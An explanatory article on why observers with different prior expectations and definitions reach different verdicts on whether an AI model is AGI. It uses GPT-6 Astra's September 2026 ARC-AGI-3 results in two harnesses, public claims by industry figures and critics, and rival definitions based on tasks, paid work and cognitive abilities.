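# Why observers with different expectations of AGI judge the same AI model differently

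## What goes into a judgment that a model is AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly the breadth of human mental ability. Researchers, companies and critics dispute the exact criterion, and when a striking new model appears, some informed people now regularly announce that AGI has arrived while others think it is still far off. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, wrote in 2026 that serious people had declared AGI achieved in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still put it a decade or more away. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra renewed the argument in September 2026.

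### Where the term came from

Researchers pursued general intelligence before the term AGI existed. Pennachin and Goertzel, in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, describe it as the original focus of AI research, which most of the field dropped because the problem proved so hard. The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is from 1997, although Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* dates it to the mid-20th century. Mark Gubrud used it that year in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper on how molecular manufacturing and advanced AI might destabilise relations between armed states. He meant systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can work wherever an industrial or military operation would otherwise need a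 human mind. They did not have to be conscious, as long as they could do work such as running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle in a person's place.

A second group came up with the same term around 2002. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book provisionally titled "Real AI", a title he thought too controversial. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". But Peter Voss, another AI developer, told an interviewer for Intel that he, Goertzel and Legg settled on the title together. Goertzel heard about Gubrud's paper only some years later. Springer published the book, *Artificial General Intelligence*, in November 2006.

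The editors wanted a contrast with "narrow AI", their term for programs that each do one specialised task, such as playing chess, diagnosing disease or proving theorems. "Strong AI" was already in circulation, but Goertzel objected to it because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed needlessly dismissive as a label for programs like the chess computer Deep Blue, and because the philosopher John Searle had already used "strong AI" for a claim about whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. "General" also recalled the g factor, the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. Goertzel admitted that the new term had faults too, since no real system is wholly general and nobody has a fully clear idea of what intelligence is.

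For a while these faults mattered little, because people used the term to distinguish AGI from narrow AI and didn't have to say where AGI began. The early accounts disagreed about what it involved. Gubrud had dropped consciousness as a requirement, while Pennachin and Goertzel described a program that would control itself "with its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and predispositions". Toner compares AGI to a fuzzy cloud. Pointing at the cloud is good enough from a distance, but she thinks current systems are inside it, past some people's definitions and well short of others'.

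### Benchmarks and timelines

Much of the evidence about what a model can do comes from benchmarks. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) adopts a definition of a benchmark as a dataset paired with a scoring metric. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) adds that a community of researchers typically chooses this combination as a shared way to compare models and treats it as representing some task or ability. A simple example is ARC-AGI, which the computer scientist François Chollet released in 2019. A model is given a few example grids of coloured squares and has to produce a new grid that completes the pattern. Chollet intended the puzzles to test flexible reasoning and the ability to learn skills not acquired in training.

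A score measures how a model did on particular questions, but most people want to know something broader. *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the larger universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the test contains only a sample of that universe. A clear difference between two models on the benchmark may therefore not be enough to show that they differ on similar questions in general.

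Concluding that a model has an ability such as reasoning takes a larger inference than concluding that it can answer "questions of that kind". Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. If a reasoning benchmark measures reasoning specifically, its ranking of models should match those of other reasoning benchmarks more closely than those of, for example, knowledge benchmarks. Often, however, rankings agreed about as well across different abilities as within one. This weakens the case for treating a high score as proof of the specific ability a benchmark is named for, though the scores could still track some broader competence.

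A timeline is a person's probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated milestone. Someone might give a 10% chance by 2028, 50% by 2035 and 90% by 2070. People usually report only the median, here 2035, which omits much of the information. Another person with the same median might give 30% by 2028, and would have far more reason to prepare now.

### The estimate and the line

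When observers publicly judge whether a model is AGI, they compare an estimate of what it can do with a threshold. They base the estimate on their prior expectations and on evidence of capability, such as benchmark scores, solved problems, completed work, and measured effects on research or employment. The threshold comes from a definition of AGI. People can argue about whether a definition is useful or faithful to earlier usage, but a higher test score cannot settle that argument.

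A small invented example shows how the parts come apart. A firm releases a model for office work, and two accountants, Rosa and Karim, examine it. Both measure its ability by the share of an accounts department's tasks that it can finish unaided, and each has a share in mind above which they would call it AGI. (Nobody should define AGI by one department's paperwork, but it keeps the arithmetic short.)

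| Case | Rosa's estimate | Rosa's line | Karim's estimate | Karim's line | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same estimate, different lines | 70% | 60% | 70% | 95% | Rosa: AGI. Karim: not AGI |
| Same line, different estimates | 97% | 95% | 70% | 95% | Rosa: AGI. Karim: not AGI |
| Both differ | 70% | 60% | 97% | 95% | Both: AGI |

When Rosa and Karim share an estimate but draw different lines, their dispute is verbal. They expect the model to finish the same amount of next month's work, and if both said "about 70% of the tasks" instead of "AGI", they would have nothing left to argue about. When they share a line but make different estimates, they disagree about the world, and a month's trial in the department would probably show one of them to be wrong. In the bottom row, they reach the same verdict while disagreeing about both the model and the word, so the number of experts who call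 a model AGI is a rather poor guide to what those experts think it can do.

Public statements show the same split. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2026 that AGI was already here. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, Huang had a modest threshold in mind, an AI agent that creates a billion-dollar app that goes viral and then fades away. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. A sceptic could agree with Huang about what these agents can do and still say that they are not AGI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disagrees about what AI can do. He calls large language models "deeply flawed imitators" and thinks that users credit them with human abilities they lack.

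Some people call a model AGI without stating their criteria. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that Huang and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, specified no definition, test or threshold when they made their AGI claims after the release of GPT-6 Astra. A listener cannot tell from such a claim what the speaker believes the model can do.

Real estimates and lines also have more than one dimension. George Musser's *Scientific American* article, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, distinguishes how general a system is from how intelligent it is. The first large language models were general but barely articulate, whereas a pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, draws his line at generality and concludes that AGI arrived when models acquired language. Someone who requires both generality and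 a high level of skill could agree with him about what those early models could do and still date AGI years later.

### How evidence should move an estimate

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, states how far a piece of evidence should shift a belief. Its odds form is the most convenient for this subject:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds a person gives a claim before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds they give it afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

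Suppose a woman is searching a field with a metal detector. She knows from past digs that about 10 in every 100 objects buried there are coins and the rest are scrap, so her prior odds that an object is a coin are 10 to 90, or 1 to 9. Her detector gives a high tone for 80% of coins and 10% of scrap. When it gives a high tone, the likelihood ratio is 80% divided by 10%, which is 8. The posterior odds are therefore 1/9 × 8, or 8 to 9, which is a probability of 8/17, or about 47%.

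Counting objects gives the same answer. If 10 coins and 90 pieces of scrap are buried, and 8 of the coins and 9 of the pieces of scrap trigger the high tone, then 8 of the 17 high tones come from coins. Bayes' rule generalizes this count. The probability that a claim is true and the evidence appears is the prior probability of the claim times the probability of the evidence if the claim is true. The probability that the claim is false and the evidence appears is calculated the same way, and dividing the first result by the second gives the posterior odds that the claim is true.

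A high tone is eight times as likely over a coin as over scrap, but hearing one still leaves the searcher slightly short of even odds because coins were rare to begin with. The absence of a high tone is also evidence. It occurs over 20% of coins and 90% of scrap, a likelihood ratio of 2/9, and would lower her probability of a coin from 10% to about 2.4%. A ratio of 1 would not change her probability.

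The rule applies only to a claim definite enough to be true or false. "This model is AGI" becomes such a claim once someone sets a threshold, such as being able to finish 95% of the department's tasks. The threshold also affects how strongly a given result supports the claim. An excellent score on a bookkeeping exam might be strong evidence that the model can do 60% of the department's work but weak evidence that it can do 95%, since many systems that can't do 95% would also pass the exam.

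### Early and late observers

Before seeing the evidence, an early observer expected AGI soon, while a late observer expected it much later or by other methods. These labels describe prior expectations, not who is right. Brockman is an early observer because in 2026 he put himself at "70 to 80% there" and forecast AGI within a couple of years. Marcus, a late observer, told an audience at the Royal Society that he had been hearing "next year" for a quarter of a century.

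Whether someone counts as an early or late observer depends on the kind of evidence being judged. In the preface to the 2007 book, Goertzel and Pennachin described their field as the attempt to engineer general intelligence in the short term, which makes them sound like very early observers. But they had backed their own design, which combined several approaches to AI in one system, and Goertzel told Musser that OpenAI's newest model still lacked a creative spark. Although he has spent decades trying to build AGI, he is a late observer when the evidence comes from large language models.

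Expecting AGI early is also different from welcoming or fearing it. Gubrud thought in 1997 that computers would match human brains at the same cost within a few decades, and worried that this would lead to an arms race between automated war machines. Goertzel and Pennachin were trying to bring AGI about. Marcus doubts that AGI is near, but he is alarmed by the trillion dollars he says society has staked on its being close. People's enthusiasm or dread is therefore an unreliable guide to when they expect AGI.

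A forecast of when AGI will arrive means little until the forecaster names the milestone. Toner proposes several that could replace "AGI": the full automation of AI research, AI as adaptable as a human being, or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. If AI had improved evenly, from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee to that of a person, she argues, it might have met the various definitions at about the same time, and the vagueness would have done little harm. Instead, AI is far above human level on some tasks and below it on others, so it may reach these milestones many years apart. Brockman's forecast concerned almost any intellectual task that a person does on a computer. Someone could accept his date for that milestone and, without contradiction, give 2045 for AI that can maintain its own power stations and chip factories.

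## One model, several verdicts: GPT-6 Astra in September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Within a week, some prominent people in AI had called it AGI and others had said it was not. Most of them were arguing from the same test, ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation co-founded by François Chollet and Mike Knoop, makes the test and published its own results for Astra on launch day.

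### How ARC-AGI-3 works

In the original ARC-AGI puzzles, a model saw a few solved examples and had to solve one more. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games with no instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, infer the goal from sparse rewards, and plan how to reach it. One of the games is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The games rely only on "core knowledge", basic notions such as what an object is, so that schooling should give no advantage.

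The score depends on efficiency as well as completion. A player who solves a level after hundreds of exploratory moves has learned it less efficiently than one who needs twenty. To set a human baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public without selecting for puzzle-solving experience or ability. It paid them $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who finished it. This excludes players who gave up, so the baseline is probably a little harder to beat than the typical person who sits down to play.

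### Two harnesses, two scores

A language model keeps no information from one request to the next unless the software around it, called the harness, passes that information on. ARC Prize ran Astra in two harnesses.

The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It supplies all the information needed to solve a game, but the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves Astra's internal reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read, and compacts the conversation when it grows long. Astra can therefore continue its earlier work without reconstructing it from notes.

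ARC Prize repeated the test at each setting of "reasoning effort", which controls how much a model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two scores that people quoted, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best result in each column. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* draws attention to the bottom row, where Astra in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none still beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. The best adapter run was also cheaper, at $18,817 against $26,098. Where both harnesses solved the same game at the same effort, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) and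 took less than a third of the time. The most likely explanation is that Astra spent much of its effort in the Standard harness repeating reasoning it had already done.

The fair score depends on what someone wants to know. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models under equal conditions, and thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. The adapter better shows how Astra performs when developers use it as OpenAI intended. It is also arguably closer to the human test, since participants kept their memories between moves. A Hacker News commenter, intenex, called the original harness "unreasonably handicapped" for largely this reason. The Next Web notes that the adapter relies on documented features that any developer can call, and ARC Prize has published its testing code, although Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the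 adapter as out of reach for rival developers.

With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had hypothesised before launching the test that action efficiency would still separate humans from AI, even on games an AI could solve. It found instead that frontier models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand how a game works.

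ARC Prize also found that Astra invented a shorthand for its notes, in which a single line recorded the positions of objects, the lengths of moving parts and the order of planned moves. In a third harness, PRO-LONG, the model could run code and wrote separate programs for navigating the maze, fighting the guards and predicting the patrols. The human players had no code interpreter, so ARC Prize treats the PRO-LONG runs as the combined performance of a model and its tools.

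OpenAI compared Astra's 99.9%, scored in a more generous harness, with the 7.8% that its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored in the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, still eight times Sol's score. According to intenex, OpenAI's scorecard also included an estimate that Sol would reach about 30% in the more generous harness. Nvidia built a harness that took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level, although clearing a level is easier than clearing it in few moves. Astra was a large advance in either harness, but some of the apparently sudden leap came from better software around the model.

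### Results on other tests

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported dozens of other scores. Several are for the kind of office work Brockman had in mind when he forecast AGI in the spring.

| Test | What it covers | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Best Claude score listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 65.7% | 72.6% | 70.2% (Opus 5) |
| Agents' Last Exam | Professional tasks | 53.6% | 59.3% | 55.5% (Opus 5) |
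| AutomationBench | Business workflows across several applications | 18.1% | 41.4% | 31.4% (Fable 5.1) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Difficult academic questions | – | 57.2% | 65.0% (Fable 5.1) |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index 4.1.1 | A composite of many tests | 60.9 | 61.2 | 65.7 (Fable 5.1) |

Astra more than doubled its predecessor's score on AutomationBench but still scored well under 50%. On the composite index that the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles, the two models scored almost the same. The firm found that Astra's hallucination rate on a knowledge test had fallen from 92% to 51%, and that it had improved at long-running knowledge work. But it did worse than Sol on a set of workplace tasks from 44 occupations, and on banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. The next day, the firm released version 4.2 of the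 index, with harder tasks and more private test questions to discourage gaming.

Someone who looked only at ARC-AGI-3 would conclude that Astra was far ahead of every earlier model, while someone who looked only at the composite index would see no progress since OpenAI's previous generation. Both scores are accurate. The index averages many abilities, so small losses in some can offset a large gain in another, whereas ARC-AGI-3 was designed to isolate an ability that earlier models conspicuously lacked.

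The Next Web reports that Emily Forlini of Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post and found five figures that had changed after publication. Astra's hallucination rate on an internal test went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. The score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, fell from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%. Sol's score on a test of recent software vulnerabilities rose from 5.5% to 11.5%, and OpenAI said it was looking into changing the score back. OpenAI also took the whole post down for a time, for reasons it said it could not disclose.

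Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, AI researchers at Stanford, called this "benchmaxxing", meaning rerunning tests under different conditions until the numbers improve. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI thought it more ordinary, since test settings are often still changing in the last hours before a launch. OpenAI said noise usually shifts such results by a few percentage points. At least one change may only reflect a switch to the best setting, which is how OpenAI's post says it chose scores throughout. An embargoed draft gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6% and the published post gave 99.9%, which are ARC Prize's adapter results at maximum and high effort respectively. The edits give good reason to distrust small differences in OpenAI's tables, but they hardly affect the argument about AGI, because ARC Prize measured and published both of its scores itself.

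### Who said what

Brockman was the first to use the term AGI. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that he told journalists on launch day that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. OpenAI's official account did not use the term. Three days later, Huang wrote on X, without qualification, that "AGI has arrived". *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that he was replying to the head of Crusoe, which built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas. The Crusoe head had called the town "the birthplace of AGI".

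The table sets these verdicts beside those of other observers, together with the criterion each one used and something each had said earlier.

| Observer | Verdict on Astra | Criterion | Earlier expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI | AGI, in his personal view | None stated with the claim | Spring 2026: "70 to 80% there", with AGI in a couple of years |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | AGI | None stated in September | 2023: AGI within five years |
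| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Calls AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" | None; considers the term very poorly defined | Late 2025: AGI "kinda went whooshing by" |
| Gary Marcus | "Probably" not AGI | Robust ability on open-ended, real-world tasks | December 2025: language models are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI |
| François Chollet | Reviewed ARC Prize's post, which makes no claim of AGI | Learning any human skill as efficiently as a human | February 2026: ARC-AGI-3 would last "about one year" |
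| Mike Knoop and ARC Prize | Too little evidence to call it AGI | The same as Chollet's | Before the test's launch: AI would need more actions than people |
| Toby Walsh, University of New South Wales | Sceptical | Matching all human cognitive capabilities | – |
| Forrester, a consultancy | AGI, but "just barely competent" | Three abilities, published in August 2025 | August 2025: first stage of AGI between 2026 and 2030 |

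Brockman's criterion for AGI is unclear. The Next Web takes him to be using OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans", but OpenAI's charter defines AGI differently, as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) quotes Rebecca Johnson, a specialist in AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, who objects to both definitions. She argues that the charter lets labour markets determine what counts as valuable, and that "generally smarter" doesn't specify which humans the system has to beat, at what, or with which tools. She concludes that Astra has not achieved AGI, because there is no stable definition by which to judge that it has.

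Huang has used at least two standards for AGI, and later gave none. In 2023, according to HotNews' *„Inteligența artificială generală a sosit”*, he described AGI as software that could pass tests of normal human intelligence at a reasonably competitive level. Jacobs (2026) reports in *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise* that Lex Fridman proposed a different test in March 2026, asking when an AI could essentially do Huang's job by starting, growing and running a technology company worth more than $1 billion. "I think it's now," Huang replied, adding that Fridman had said a billion but had not said "forever". Fridman's test was more demanding, but Huang interpreted it as one that a short-lived viral app could meet.

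Roytburg (2026) points out in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that Huang had dropped the billion-dollar company from his argument by September. Gil Luria, a technology analyst, told Roytburg that Astra could build one in theory, but that until somebody sees it happen "it's a hypothetical". Huang's enthusiasm for the term AGI is also recent. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* notes that he said on an earnings call in August that AGI should not be the industry's real goal. He had an obvious commercial reason to celebrate a model trained on Nvidia's chips, though that doesn't make his claim false.

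Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already more or less declared AGI. NDTV's *Every Tech Bro Loves His Movable AGI Goalpost* quotes him as saying in late 2025, "Okay, fine, we built AGIs." By Astra's launch, he was dismissing the term as marketing.

On the day of the launch, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive and probably a genuine advance in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, but wrote that success on ARC-AGI was not proof of AGI "despite the name of the task". He cared about how robust Astra's abilities were, and suspected that it would have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. The next day, in *Pause OpenAI, now*, Marcus (2026) repeated that Astra "probably wasn't AGI". Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus had used the same standard that February in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, arguing that general intelligence had always meant flexible competence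 in unfamiliar situations and that benchmark scores could not establish it.

Press reports disagree about how Astra does on the ten tasks that Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, bet on in 2024. In his launch-day post, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had done any of them, and that he wanted to see whether Astra could make progress. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* reports that three days later he thought Astra might complete one or two. The difference matters little because the bet required eight.

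ARC Prize had said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3, before anyone had beaten the test, that saturating it would not prove AGI. It kept to that position after Astra, writing that the model showed "meaningful progress towards generalization" but that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The benchmark's games are closed worlds with fixed rules and definite goals, which makes them a poor stand-in for most of what people do. Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". Walsh, the chief scientist of his university's AI institute, made a similar point to Information Age, and said he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. His verdict is the easiest of these to check, because a few convincing examples would confirm it.

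Forrester makes the most explicit case in favour. Its report *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* applies a definition the firm had published thirteen months earlier, which describes AGI as software that works towards goals on its own in many domains and can pick up new skills, work with people and other machines, and make its own software tools. The firm had divided AGI into four stages, called competent, independent, strategic and perhaps superintelligent. A competent system works effectively within one domain under close supervision, carries out related tasks over several days, notices gaps in its knowledge, and refines what it does through memory and self-criticism.

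Publishing the criteria in advance protects Forrester from the charge of inventing a definition to suit the model, but Astra does not fit those criteria neatly. Forrester counts tool-building as met because Astra wrote its own code libraries while playing. ARC Prize saw this in the PRO-LONG harness, which gave Astra a place to run code, and not in either of the runs whose scores Forrester quotes. Forrester counts self-learning as barely met, since Astra loses whatever it learns when the session ends. It calls collaboration "the thin leg" and at one point says Astra passes the threshold for only two of the three abilities, yet it concludes that Astra meets the definition. Its requirement that AGI act across domains is also in some tension with its first stage of AGI, which works in one domain under close supervision. A reader could accept every observation Forrester makes about Astra and still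 think "competent AGI" is a generous name for it.

### How far expectations predicted verdicts

At first sight, prior expectations predict these verdicts well. Brockman and Huang expected AGI soon and announced that it had arrived. Marcus, who expected AGI to come from other methods, did not. Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) reports that he argued in December 2025 that language models were not delivering the revolution their developers promised and probably never would, although AGI might deliver it.

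But much of this agreement only shows that the observers kept their earlier views, so we learn very little about Astra from their verdicts. Huang had declared in March, before Astra existed, that AGI had arrived, and Altman had done so the year before. Someone who already believed this could not learn it from Astra. Marcus had rejected such claims in February for nearly the same reasons he gave in September.

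Brockman's assessment moved from "70 to 80% there" in the spring to "there" in September. In the spring he also forecast that AI would be able to do almost any intellectual task that a person does on a computer, a claim that tests can partly check. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which both test that kind of work, and these scores seem too low to count as "almost any". Either he relied on other evidence, such as his own experience of using the model, or his threshold for AGI had dropped to a level that Astra met.

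Several cases fit the pattern badly:

- **ARC Prize and Chollet** underestimated how efficiently a model would play, and still declined to call it AGI. Intenex quotes Chollet as having expected in February that the test would survive for about a year, and Astra saturated it in September. Their estimate of AI's abilities rose, but their line had always been the ability to learn any human skill, which a set of closed games could not show that Astra had crossed.
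- **Forrester** had a forecast window of 2026 to 2030, which doesn't make it an especially early observer, and said yes. Its first stage was simply easy to reach. It also wrote that the stage had arrived "a year earlier than anybody thought remotely possible", although its own window had opened in 2026.
- **Altman** is an early observer by any measure and treated the question as unimportant. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, took a different line again. On the day of Huang's post he published an essay arguing that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on scaling at full speed for much longer. He took the technology at least as seriously as Huang did, without resting the case on whether to call it AGI.

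Marcus's "no" on AGI also leaves out part of his reaction. The launch raised his opinion of OpenAI's model and strengthened his confidence in his own theory. He had campaigned for nearly a decade for systems that build explicit symbolic models of the world, and ARC Prize's account of Astra's shorthand described something very like such a model. He found this "extraordinarily vindicating".

Even if every case had fitted, a list like this could not show that expectations cause verdicts, because it includes only people whom journalists quoted, and journalists look for a clear contrast. Suppose that 30 of 100 early observers and 20 of 100 late observers would call Astra AGI. The two groups hardly differ, but a reporter who wants a debate will probably contact a few of the 30 early observers who say yes and a few of the 80 late observers who say no. Readers of the article will then see a perfect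 correlation.

People who expect AGI soon are also more likely to join an AI company, own shares in it, use its models all day, and favour a definition of AGI that its models can meet. Any of these could produce the same verdict. The cases are not independent either, since Chollet and Knoop run the same foundation and Brockman and Altman run the same company. To separate the influences, a researcher would have to choose a sample without knowing its members' views, record their forecasts and definitions before a release, and ask all of them about the same model afterwards. The sample would then not depend on whom a reporter chose to call, though the study would still not be an experiment.

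### The score after September

The ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard in ARC Prize's *Results* lists Astra at 99.95%, which corresponds to the adapter score. By mid-November, five other entries had joined it above 96%.

| Date listed (2026) | Model | Company | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 September | GPT-6 (Astra) | OpenAI | 99.95% |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 96.37% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 97.46% |
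| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | OpenAI | 100.00% |

The test still separated these models from the rest of the field. xAI's Grok 4.7, which the leaderboard dates to 21 September, scored 10.05%, and an October version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 5.81%. But within about ten weeks, it no longer separated the leading models from one another. By then, anyone who had called Astra AGI because of its ARC-AGI-3 score would have had to say the same of models from three companies, or explain what else Astra had that the others lacked.

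## How the definition of AGI decides the verdict

Nearly everyone who defines AGI compares it with human beings, but they measure different things. Some look at how well a system performs across a wide range of tasks. Others look at how much paid work it could take over, how each of its mental abilities compares with a person's, or how efficiently it learns something new. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

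### Performance across many tasks

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scheme called Levels of AGI. Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, a post from early 2026, explains it by imagining a list of every task an AI might do. A system is general if it can do many of them and capable if it does them well. A chess computer is narrow but strong, while the early language model GPT-2 was perhaps general but weak. Both properties come in degrees, so any line is somewhat arbitrary, but Todd thinks human level is a natural place to draw it. An AI with a narrower range than people remains a tool, whereas one that could do almost everything they do would be more like an addition to the workforce, or even a new species.

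The scheme compares AI with skilled people. A "competent AGI" does at least as well as the median skilled person on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and an "expert AGI" matches the 90th percentile. This is a much higher standard than a comparison with people in general. Most people know no Portuguese, so a model could translate it better than most people and still be worse than the average translator. The DeepMind researchers rated the models of 2023 as "emerging AGI", the level below competent, and according to Todd they kept that rating in a 2025 update. It's hard to say how they would rate GPT-6 Astra because, as Aguilera Briones (2026) points out in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, they described the kind of tests that someone would need to build but didn't supply them.

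In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a later DeepMind team (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) tried to make the comparison more exact by replacing the open-ended list of tasks with ten mental faculties. Eight are basic, such as perception, attention, memory, reasoning, and metacognition (the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. An AI system and a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would take the same private tests of each faculty under the same conditions. Researchers would then report the percentage of those adults the system beat on each faculty.

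This comparison group is less demanding than skilled practitioners, but the system has to do well on every faculty at once. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, takes Burnell and colleagues to mean that an AGI must at least match the median person on all ten faculties. They are more cautious in the paper itself, writing that such a system would probably perform well in many real-world settings, and that even one at the 99th percentile on every faculty would need further scrutiny before anyone drew conclusions.

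No current model has a published profile of this kind. The paper shows only hypothetical systems, because good tests are scarce for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. DeepMind announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for outside researchers to help create the missing tests. Burnell and colleagues would also test a whole system, including its built-in tools and memory, an approach that favours the higher of Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores. They concede that the intelligence people attribute to a model then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator.

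### Paid work

Todd interprets the standard in OpenAI's charter, "most economically valuable work", to mean that employers would rather hire the AI than a person for almost any job. In early 2026, he thought AI clearly fell short of that. Astra later scored 41.4% on a test of business workflows, which suggests that AI still fell short in September, although no benchmark covers more than a small fraction of paid work.

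The charter leaves open how to count "most". In an economy of ten workers, six might be clerks who earn $20,000 each and four might be surgeons who earn $100,000 each. An AI that is better than all the clerks and none of the surgeons would outperform humans in 60% of the jobs but only 23% of the work by value, since the clerks earn $120,000 of the $520,000 wage bill. Whether an observer would call it AGI depends on whether they count jobs or wages.

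In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) gives a general mathematical argument that calling a system AGI has a definite meaning only when the speaker specifies a family of tasks, how likely each task is to come up, how to score performance, and what resources the system may use. Without these, Majumdar argues, the claim is undefined rather than false. In the ten-worker economy, changing the weights on the tasks was enough to reverse the verdict. Some choices still make more sense than others for a given purpose. A minister worried about unemployment has good reason to count jobs, and one worried about tax revenue has good reason to count wages.

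An economic definition also mixes ability with cost, since a firm may replace a worker with a machine that does the job worse if it is cheap enough. It leaves out the many unpaid things people do with their minds. The most extreme version appears in a contract. Kahn recounts a 2024 report in the technology publication The Information that an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as technology that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. This is easier to check than most definitions, but profit is a poor measure of intelligence. A mediocre model might meet the threshold if it had no competitors, and price competition might keep a brilliant one below it. OpenAI reportedly lost money in 2025 despite $13 billion in revenue.

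### A profile of mental abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the threshold for AGI at the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It measures this using Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a psychological framework that divides general intelligence into broad abilities. Psychologists developed the theory over the past century by giving people many different mental tests and finding which scores tend to rise and fall together. Most major IQ tests now follow it.

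Hendrycks and colleagues adapt it into ten domains, each worth 10% of an "AGI score". A system that scores 100% counts as AGI. The table shows their results, converted into a percentage of the marks available in each domain.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80% | 90% |
| Reading and writing | 60% | 100% |
| Mathematics | 40% | 100% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 70% |
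| Working memory | 20% | 40% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40% | 40% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 40% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 60% |
| Speed | 30% | 30% |
| **AGI score** | **27%** | **57%** |

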